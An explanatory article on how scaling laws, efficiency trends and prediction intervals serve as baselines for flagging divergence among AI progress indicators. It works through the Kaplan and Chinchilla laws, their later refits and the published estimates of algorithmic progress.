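# Scaling laws and efficiency trends as baselines for detecting divergence among AI indicators

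## What a divergence alarm compares and where its expected values come from

A divergence alarm is a rule that flags when one measure of AI progress departs from what other measures, or its own past, would predict. It compares an observed value, such as a new model's test score, with an expected value from a baseline, which is a relationship or trend drawn from earlier data. The gap between the two values is called the residual, and someone should investigate when it exceeds a set limit. For quantities that grow by addition, such as points on an index, the residual is the observed value minus the expected one. For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as computing power, it is the observed value divided by the expected one, so 1 means on trend and 2 means twice what the trend implied.

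A residual can therefore change without any new observation. If someone re-estimates the baseline, last month's anomaly may shrink, grow or vanish.

Analysts have built such rules in several ways. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of abrupt jumps in the history of technology, measures residuals in time, as the number of years by which an advance came earlier than the old trend predicted. Ten years early counts as a moderate discontinuity and a hundred as a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares rates instead. It splits a trend in AI capability at the date where a change of slope fits best, divides the later slope by the earlier one, and treats a ratio above 2 as a detected acceleration. On synthetic data that contained no acceleration, the rule still reported one 38% of the time on average, and noise delayed detection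 when there was an acceleration. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. Ho and colleagues recommend the rule only as a prompt for further investigation, which seems right given its error rate.

### What the baselines predict

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. Its average error at this task is the loss. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

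Outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a training run used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, does this in two ways. The first multiplies chip time by the chip's speed and utilization. For example, a V100 chip running for 2,500 days at 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilization performs 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second counts operations directly. In a standard network, each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and the corrections afterwards triple that, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

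A scaling law is a baseline for loss, a fitted formula that predicts how far a model's error should fall as developers add parameters, data or computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, reports that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that it is an observed regularity that may break down beyond the range observed so far. Scaling laws also predict only a technical metric. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved about as much as scaling laws implied.

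Other baselines predict change over time. An efficiency baseline predicts how much less compute a fixed level of performance will need each year. This decline is usually called algorithmic progress, though it also reflects better training data. A price baseline predicts how fast a given capability, or the hardware behind it, gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. A capability baseline plots scores against dates and extends the line, often using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. This method needs no data on compute or cost, but without that data it can't show why a score left the trend.

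Effective compute combines the compute and efficiency baselines. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If better methods let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten.

### A worked example

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts annual growth at 4x for training compute and 3x for efficiency, so effective compute should grow 12x a year.

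Suppose that an analyst then observes a 30-fold rise in effective compute. The analyst can't measure this directly, so they infer it by estimating how much more compute last year's methods would have needed to match the new model's performance. That estimate uses a scaling law, so the observed value also depends on a baseline. Dividing the observed 30 by the expected 12 leaves a factor of 2.5 unexplained. At 12 times a year, that is a little over four months of progress, so the model came about four months early. If the alarm's limit is a factor of 2, this residual triggers it.

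If efficiency instead grows 8-fold a year, the expected rise is 4 × 8 = 32, the ratio is 0.94, and the anomaly disappears, even though the model and its performance are unchanged.

Both rates of efficiency growth are within the range of serious estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives compute growth of about 5 times a year and efficiency growth of 2 to 6 times, so combined growth of 10 to 30 times a year would be expected. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. With fivefold compute growth, that guess raises the expected combined growth to 50 times a year, so an observed 30 would be a shortfall.

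The error also compounds. An analyst who assumes an annual growth factor of 3 when the true factor is 8 will be off by a factor of 2.7 after one year, 7 after two and 19 after three. If the baseline isn't corrected, it will eventually trigger almost any alarm, even though the underlying trend hasn't changed.

### Four ways a baseline can be wrong

The baseline in the example had a wrong constant. A baseline can also have the wrong functional form, use the wrong reference group or period, or leave out an input. Any of these errors can produce a false alarm or hide a real departure.

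A baseline can have the right form but the wrong constants. The 12-times baseline gave a false alarm because its efficiency rate was too low. The opposite error can cause a missed alarm. If the analyst assumes an efficiency rate of 8 when the true rate is 3, the observed 30 looks routine, although it is two and a half times what compute and known efficiency gains can account for.

A baseline has the wrong functional form if it fits a straight line to data that bend, or holds fixed a quantity that should vary. The simplest version of effective compute risks the second error because it treats an efficiency gain as the same at every scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Anyone who applied the gain from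 the small experiment to the large one would find an unexplained factor of about 4, even though no new invention had caused it.

Ignoring a bend in the trend can hide a change just as easily. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data to May 2024, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 5.3 times a year when a single line is fitted to everything since 2010, but 4.2 times a year after 2018 when the line is allowed to bend. If growth sped up again from 4.2 to 5.3 times a year, an analyst using the single line would see nothing unusual, even though after three years compute would be about twice what the 4.2 rate predicts. A more flexible baseline can also raise more alarms. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it compared them with one linear trend, but found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it used several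 separate linear trends.

The measured trend depends on the reference group and period chosen. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had wanted to predict GPT-4's training compute, starting from GPT-3, which was released in May 2020 and trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that, from 2010 to June 2020, compute grew 3.2 times a year among notable models (roughly, those with many citations, record results or wide use) and 6.9 times a year among frontier models, which it defines as those in the top ten by compute at release. Using later data, Epoch AI recommends a baseline of 4 to 5 times a year. Extending each rate to GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives the following predictions.

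| Growth rate per year | Source of the rate | Expected compute, March 2023 | GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as a multiple of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 |
| 4× | Recommended range, low end | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |
| 5× | Recommended range, high end | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| 6.9× | Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 |

With a limit of 2 in either direction, GPT-4 triggers the alarm for being too large on the top row and too small on the bottom row, but does not trigger it in between. Epoch AI says a projection using rates from 3 to 7 would have been much less certain but still reasonably consistent with GPT-4. That holds if the forecaster treats 3 and 7 as the ends of a range, but with either rate alone, GPT-4 would have looked like an anomaly.

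Two unusual systems can shift a baseline. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games, and including them lowers the estimate of frontier compute growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. The choice of period also matters. The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5 times a year between 2017 and 2024, largely because these models began small and caught up with the rest of the field. For the largest of them, it has grown about 5 times a year since mid-2020. If the catch-up rate is the baseline, ordinary growth looks like a slump, and a real acceleration from 5 to 9 times a year goes unnoticed.

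A missing input affects the result but does not appear in the baseline. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists three uses of compute that standard figures omit. One is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's compute makes efficiency appear to have jumped about 33-fold, but the gain disappears when the teacher's compute is included, because the total is then 103% of what the teacher alone needed. A company that already owns the teacher does save that compute, but most of the saving should not count as progress in an estimate of how fast methods are improving.

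OpenAI's GPT-5 is a larger example. It was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it on a range of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A baseline that used only total training compute would have predicted a weaker model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the result to OpenAI's decision to use a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the stage after the initial training on text. Leaving a factor out of the baseline can also prevent an alarm. If gains from training stalled while developers let their models think for longer over each question, scores might stay on trend, and an alarm based only on scores would miss the stall.

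### Two sources of uncertainty in the error band

Even a well-chosen baseline gives a range of plausible values, and an alarm's threshold should reflect that range. Uncertainty about the trend widens the range, because the analyst estimates the trend from a finite set of past models. The scatter of new models around the trend widens it further, and would remain even if the analyst knew the trend exactly, because developers differ, tests are noisy and compute figures are estimates.

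For a straight line, statisticians have an exact formula for the combined range, the prediction interval. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a university statistics course, gives it as

$$\hat{y} \pm t\,\sqrt{MSE\left(1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\right)}$$

Here ŷ is the expected value at x (for example, a release date), n is the number of past observations, x̄ is their average date, and MSE is the variance of their scatter around the line. The multiplier t is about 2 for a 95% interval with a reasonable amount of data. Inside the brackets, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation, and the other two terms account for uncertainty in the line's height and slope. More data shrinks those two terms towards zero but doesn't change the 1.

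Epoch AI reports that training compute grows by a factor of about 5 a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That interval describes the trend, and it is easy to misapply to individual models. One company's next model can fall well outside it even if the trend hasn't changed.

The band is too narrow if it leaves out either uncertainty about the baseline or noise in the observation. If each alone would justify a limit of 2.1, an analyst who considered only one would raise an alarm over the earlier unexplained factor of 2.5. But if the two are independent, their variances add on a logarithmic scale, and the combined limit is about 2.9, which is above 2.5.

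In practice even the combined formula tends to be too optimistic. It applies within the range of the data, but an alarm about new models nearly always requires extrapolating beyond that range. The (x − x̄)² term widens the band with distance, but it assumes that the line stays straight. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) explains that forecasts usually do worse than a model's fit to past data would suggest, because the analyst may have chosen the wrong model or the world may change after the fit. *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the statistics blog Hyndsight, reports that for one common family of forecasting models, intervals meant to cover 95% of outcomes covered only 71% to 87% of data held back from the fit. An alarm set at the edge of such an interval, with a planned false-alarm rate of 5%, would go off 13% to 29% of the time.

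Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. Twelve independent comparisons, each with a true 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Noise tends to average out as observations accumulate, but an error in the baseline does not, because every new model is compared with the same mistaken expectation. Ten models in a row above a trend line may therefore reflect either acceleration or a single error in the line's slope.

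## The compute-to-loss scaling law and its revisions, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have revised the standard scaling law for loss several times since 2020. After a 2022 revision, a model that had seemed surprisingly good was about as good as the law predicted. A 2024 revision raised the expected loss of a trillion-parameter model by about 0.08, without any new training runs.

The loss on each token is defined here as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The model's loss is the average over all tokens. A loss of 1.8 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 17%.

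### The 2020 law and its advice on model size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along smooth curves. With plenty of data, doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5%. One formula covered both model size and data:

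$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters excluding the embedding tables that turn tokens into numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. The exponents α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103 control how fast the loss falls as the model or the dataset grows. The constants N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³ set the scales for N and D.

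The formula sets no minimum loss, so unlimited parameters and data would bring the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must eventually level off, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using extra compute mostly to train bigger models. It found that the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of compute and the best amount of data as the 0.27 power, so ten times the compute called for a model more than five times as large but less than twice as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

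Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their law would fail. They advised increasing training data as about the 0.26 power of compute, but avoiding overfitting required increasing it as the 0.54 power. The law would therefore eventually predict a lower loss than the data could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and warned that the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Gopher used 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range, so anyone using the 2020 law as a baseline had good reason to widen the error band at the scale where the first large anomaly appeared.

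### Chinchilla under the old law and the new one

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to test a new scaling law. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used three methods to derive the law from more than 400 training runs.

The first method trained each model size for four different lengths of time and picked out the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels. The second fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. Very small and very large models both did badly, which left a valley in the loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to find its lowest point. The third method fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

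$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the total number of parameters, including embeddings. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by finite model size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite training data. A and B scale these terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The paper's fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

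The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Training compute C is about 6ND, so for a fixed C, a larger model must train on less data. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which makes the best model size grow as C to the power β/(α+β). If α and β are about equal, that power is about a half, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The three methods estimated the power at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

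The gap between the recommended model sizes is modest at small compute budgets but large at the frontier. At 10²¹ FLOP, the recommended size was 4.68 billion parameters under Hoffmann and colleagues' reading of the 2020 law and 2.86 billion under their own first method. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. At Gopher's budget, which was 576 times larger, extrapolating with each method's exponent gives about 480 billion and 69 billion parameters.

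Chinchilla, the full-scale test, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for about the same compute. Kaplan's formula with the constants above predicts a loss of 1.63 for Gopher and 1.69 for Chinchilla, about 4% higher. A second formula in the 2020 paper, for models that stop training early and have more data than they use, narrows the gap to about 1% but still gives Gopher the lower loss. The 2022 formula reverses the order, predicting 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla.

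Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Hoffmann and colleagues were somewhat cautious about that result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data, which was more likely to include the test text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Human forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla appeared.

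An analyst using the 2020 law would have reported a model that did far better than the law predicted for its size and data, and might have suspected an undisclosed invention, although the result was routine under the 2022 law. The change in training recipe may itself have been progress, and some estimates of algorithmic progress count it as an efficiency gain.

The result supports the new law because Hoffmann and colleagues made the prediction before they trained Chinchilla, whose compute budget was about 190 times the largest in their second method. However, they acknowledged that the test compared only two models.

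### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, so short runs stopped before the rate had come down and ended with a higher loss than they could have reached. That would make training on less data seem less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends at larger sizes.

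Two later studies found that the schedule explained little. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and then changed the set-up one step at a time. The best model size grows as compute raised to a power, and the figures below give that power.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
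| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first correction matters because the last layer, which turns the model's output into token probabilities, makes up a large share of a small model. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the largest models in the experiment and 90% for the smallest. The second concerns warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was at least as long as the best training run for small models. Those models had to train on extra data to get past it, so the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly with compute, while the best model size seemed to grow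 quickly. Matching the decay schedule to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, changed the power by only 0.03, and the last row reaches their value with no decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They assumed the 2022 Chinchilla formula was true, simulated training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan had used, and excluded embeddings from the parameter count. The best model size then appeared to grow as the 0.74 to 0.78 power of compute, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five very small models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

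The two explanations overlap but weight the causes differently, perhaps partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.88 from their raw runs and 0.73 after correcting for batch size, the amount of text processed at each step. Porian's team started from 0.88, and Pearce and Song started from 0.73. Both studies support the 2022 value and trace much of the earlier one to counting choices that hardly matter for a large model but distort the results for a small one.

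Pearce and Song also identify a fault in the formula itself. Kaplan's curve relating loss to compute had no floor, so it had to fit a flattening trend with a single power law. Its exponent of 0.057 describes how fast the whole loss falls as compute grows, while the 2022 law's exponent of 0.178 describes only the part of the loss above the floor. An analyst who put one exponent into the other law's formula would get a badly wrong expected loss.

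### The 2024 replication

Hoffmann's third method is the one that supplies a loss baseline, because it predicts the loss for any combination of parameters and tokens, but it turned out to contain a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 study from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a figure in Hoffmann's paper that showed each training run as a dot. Each dot's position gave the model size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five outliers that had very little training data for their model size.

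The published formula fitted these points badly, and rounding caused most of the visible misfit. The paper printed β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a dataset of 10¹¹ tokens, that difference raises the data penalty by about 13%.

The other cause was that the optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants, stopped before it found the best fit. It stopped early because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the value being minimized too small. The lead authors confirmed the error.

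Early stopping also explained some of the narrow confidence intervals. The 2022 paper put the power for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the published precision would have required over 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. An alarm using the published interval as its error band would have flagged almost any new estimate as a departure.

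The problem was already visible in the 2022 paper, where the first method gave an optimum of 1.5 trillion tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model and the third gave 4.1 trillion. Besiroglu and colleagues' new constants remove the conflict by lowering the third method's ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which matches the first two methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla. The optimal ratio is still uncertain at large scale. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

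The replication also had an error. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, extracted the same points directly from the original file and got model sizes that differed from the replication's by about 10%. Besiroglu's team had slightly misjudged the position of the axis labels, which they estimated from the height of the lettering. After correction, the direct fit still had a floor of 1.82, and refitting to random resamples of the data gave a floor of 1.80 with a standard error of 0.03. The correction therefore did little to support the original constants.

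By then other work had built on them. In a summary of the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that may need revision, including a widely read blog post arguing that developers might run out of training data and several studies by Epoch AI, one of which put an upper bound on the compute needed to automate research. None of these studies had misused the formula.

### One model under two sets of constants

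Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the constants as printed in 2022, the size penalty is 0.034 and the data penalty is 0.077. Adding these to the floor of 1.69 gives an expected loss of 1.80, compared with 1.79 using the unrounded constants.

The refit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Its penalties are 0.032 and 0.028, and the expected loss is 1.88. Both fits come from the same experiments, and they agree for small models.

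| Parameters and tokens | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion, 20 trillion | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The first row lies within the range of the data, and there the unrounded original and the refit are indistinguishable. The refit has a higher loss floor than the original and a data penalty that fades faster. The two fits are hard to tell apart using small models, but at a million times the compute their predicted losses differ by 0.08.

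Suppose the developer measures a loss of 1.81. This is slightly worse than the original law predicts, so an analyst using that law would look for a fault in training. But it is also below the refit's floor of about 1.82, which no amount of compute should reach. An analyst using the refit would therefore look for a breakthrough, or for test questions that had leaked into the training data.

Calling a loss of 1.81 "impossible" is too strong, because the floor is uncertain. The refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03, and 1.81 is only 0.007 below it. The blog's resampled constants put the floor at 1.80, which makes a loss of 1.81 possible, though it should take thousands of times more compute. A sensible analyst who saw 1.81 would first doubt the estimate of the floor. But the measurement would still be 0.07 below the refit's expected loss, more than twice that standard error, and would deserve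 a closer look.

Even the "slight" disappointment depends on the units. Measured in loss, the shortfall under the original law is 0.01 or 0.02. It looks larger in compute, because the curve is so flat near the floor that tiny differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Under the law, a run with the same ratio of tokens to parameters should have reached 1.81 with about 60% of the actual compute using the printed constants, or about 40% using the unrounded ones. The actual compute was therefore 1.7 or 2.5 times the predicted amount, so an alarm with a limit of 2 would go off only with the unrounded constants.

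### How much depends on the fitting method

Researchers found the mistakes in the 2022 fit because its figure happened to contain recoverable data. Many scaling studies are harder to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers, 45 of which expressed their trend as a power law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared their analysis code and 17 provided their scores or trained models.

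Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of training runs, changing one choice at a time, and every choice they tried affected the result. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law recommended a ratio below 18 for large budgets, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it recommended a ratio above 22. Removing the largest models also shifted the recommendation substantially. The result also depended on where the search for the best fit started. On the data recovered from the Chinchilla figure, a search that started at Hoffmann's published constants ended close to them, although a search from thousands of starting points found a better fit. Checking a baseline by starting from its published constants may therefore reproduce them even when a better fit exists.

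The second Chinchilla method avoids that kind of search but has a different weakness. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested it on noise-free artificial data with a known answer. The method fits a parabola to the loss curve, but the actual curve is asymmetric unless α and β are equal, so the bottom of the parabola misses the true minimum. The estimate is off by the same factor at every budget, so the estimated growth rate is correct but the whole line is too high or too low.

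With the published Chinchilla constants, this error is small, about 5% of the recommended tokens when the models range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size and 0.3% when they range from half to double. A worse problem arises when researchers misjudge the best size and sample mostly on one side of it. If their guess drifts as budgets grow, the estimated rate of growth is also wrong, and extrapolation magnifies the error.

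Czech and colleagues then recovered the data behind Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, from another published figure. The second method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the full formula. At Llama 3's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they estimate the error would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million (90% interval: $412,000 to $2.9 million). When they removed the sets of runs that were off-center or too flat to show a clear minimum, the two methods gave nearly the same recommendation.

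A 60% error in the number of tokens wastes only 6.5% of compute because, for a fixed compute budget, loss changes little near the optimal token count. An alarm that compared Llama 3's loss with its compute would barely detect the bias, while one that compared its token count with the recommended count might well go off. In the same comparison on the original Chinchilla data, the share of wasted compute was larger, at 37.9% before the filtering and 12.5% after it.

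### What the laws still predict

The advice to scale parameters and data together has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts could be interpreted in ways that differed by up to 15.2%. They repeated the refit with each interpretation and always got about 20 tokens per parameter.

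They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the recommended ratio but left it steady as compute grew. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, distorted the results more, moving α from 0.20 to 0.48 and making the recommended ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out embeddings is roughly this kind of error, which fits Pearce and Song's account of what went wrong in 2020.

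Scaling formulas predict loss reliably mainly near the runs used to fit them. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas inside and outside the fitted range. On one set of runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation, but its error far outside the range was about three times its error inside. A newer formula halved the error inside the range but did hardly better far outside it. When the fit used a sparser selection of the same runs, though, the newer formula cut the error far outside the range from 9.8 to 1.6. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found no consensus on how far it is safe to extrapolate. Only 13 of those papers involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

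A scaling law's accuracy depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters in the runs it was fitted to, as well as on their scale. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to runs that all had the same ratio and tested them on runs with other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation and Kaplan's explained 50%. Developers often train small models on far more data than the compute-optimal amount because small models are cheaper to run, so a baseline drawn only from compute-optimal models may wrongly flag an ordinary small model as divergent.

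### Why losses on different datasets are not comparable

These predictions all apply to one dataset, tokenized in one way. The floor E measures how unpredictable that text is, so it differs between datasets. On the Pile, the same Chinchilla model had a loss of 0.337 bits per byte for GitHub code, 0.714 for one collection of books and 1.111 for a set of mathematics problems.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose that two models assign the same probability to a document, but the second model's tokenizer splits it into 10% fewer tokens. The same total loss is divided among fewer tokens, so a loss of 1.80 per token becomes 2.00. That change is more than twice the gap between the two fits for the trillion-parameter model, and it doesn't indicate which model is better. Kaplan and colleagues warned that N_c and D_c depend on the tokenizer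 and have no fundamental meaning. For the same reason, the losses that their law and Hoffmann's give for Gopher, 1.63 and 1.97, are not predictions of the same measurement.

Measuring loss per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer, but the loss still depends on the text. Changes in loss carry over between datasets better than absolute levels do. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages, the loss was higher than on the original text by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. An analyst who moves a baseline to a new dataset can therefore start by assuming a similar trend, but has to measure the new level before treating any gap as a residual.

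## Estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year

Each scaling law above describes training with one set of methods. Methods and data improve, so an alarm that covers more than a few months must include an estimate of algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year. After two years, a developer aiming for the same performance would need a ninth of the original compute at the low rate and a 3,600th at the high one.

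The estimates differ in large part because they measure different things. Some use loss on text and others use test scores. Some track the most capable models, while others track the cheapest model to reach a level already achieved. Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually take it to be whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that known inputs don't explain. Anything researchers don't count, such as better data, ends up in the estimate.

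### The 2024 estimate from published models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Epoch AI compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

Anson Ho, who led the study, and his co-authors started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and let the value of each parameter and each token grow exponentially with the calendar. The part of the loss that comes from limited data then becomes

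$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}$$

D is the number of training tokens, β is the data exponent of the Chinchilla formula, Y is the year and Y₀ is a reference year. The new term, β_year, measures how fast the loss falls with time. Dividing β_year by β converts a year of better methods into the equivalent growth in data. A matching term covers parameters, and the two together give the reduction in compute. The method holds the loss fixed and lets everything else about the models vary.

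Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this model assumes all labs have equally good methods in a given year. But some labs are ahead, and a lab's methods affect how much data and compute it chooses to use. If the better labs also use more data, the model understates progress because it attributes some of the methods' effect to the data. If they use less, it overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year came out as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

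Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overstated algorithmic progress. It estimated β at about 0.04, but controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. Suppose that better methods cut the data part of the loss by 10% in a year. If β is 0.37, a lab could have achieved the same cut with a third more data. If β is 0.04, it would have needed 14 times as much, so the same improvement in methods counts as much more progress. Whitfill's first guess is that the 2024 study overstated the growth rate about ninefold, which would reduce the estimate from 2.8 times a year to roughly 1.1. This correction is rough because the two values of β could differ for other reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the difference to the size of the models in its dataset.

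The error interval has changed more than the central estimate. The original interval corresponds to 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. In a February 2026 essay by Ho, Epoch AI used updated data and got 1.5 to 64 times a year. A new estimate of 10 times a year would fall outside the original interval but within the updated one.

### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind these gains. They took the 2024 study to imply a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce that gain by experiment.

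The first experiments were ablations, which removed one improvement at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They covered activation functions, position encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers, and most of these improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

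Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers: 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 times for better datasets and 1.6 times for better tokenizers. These raised the total to 76 times, which is still only about 1/290 of 22,000.

Their second set of experiments explained most of the shortfall. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on a range of compute budgets. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened as compute grew, and moving from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's also saves more at large budgets. But a "retro" Transformer without the later refinements improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, which suggests that those refinements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale.

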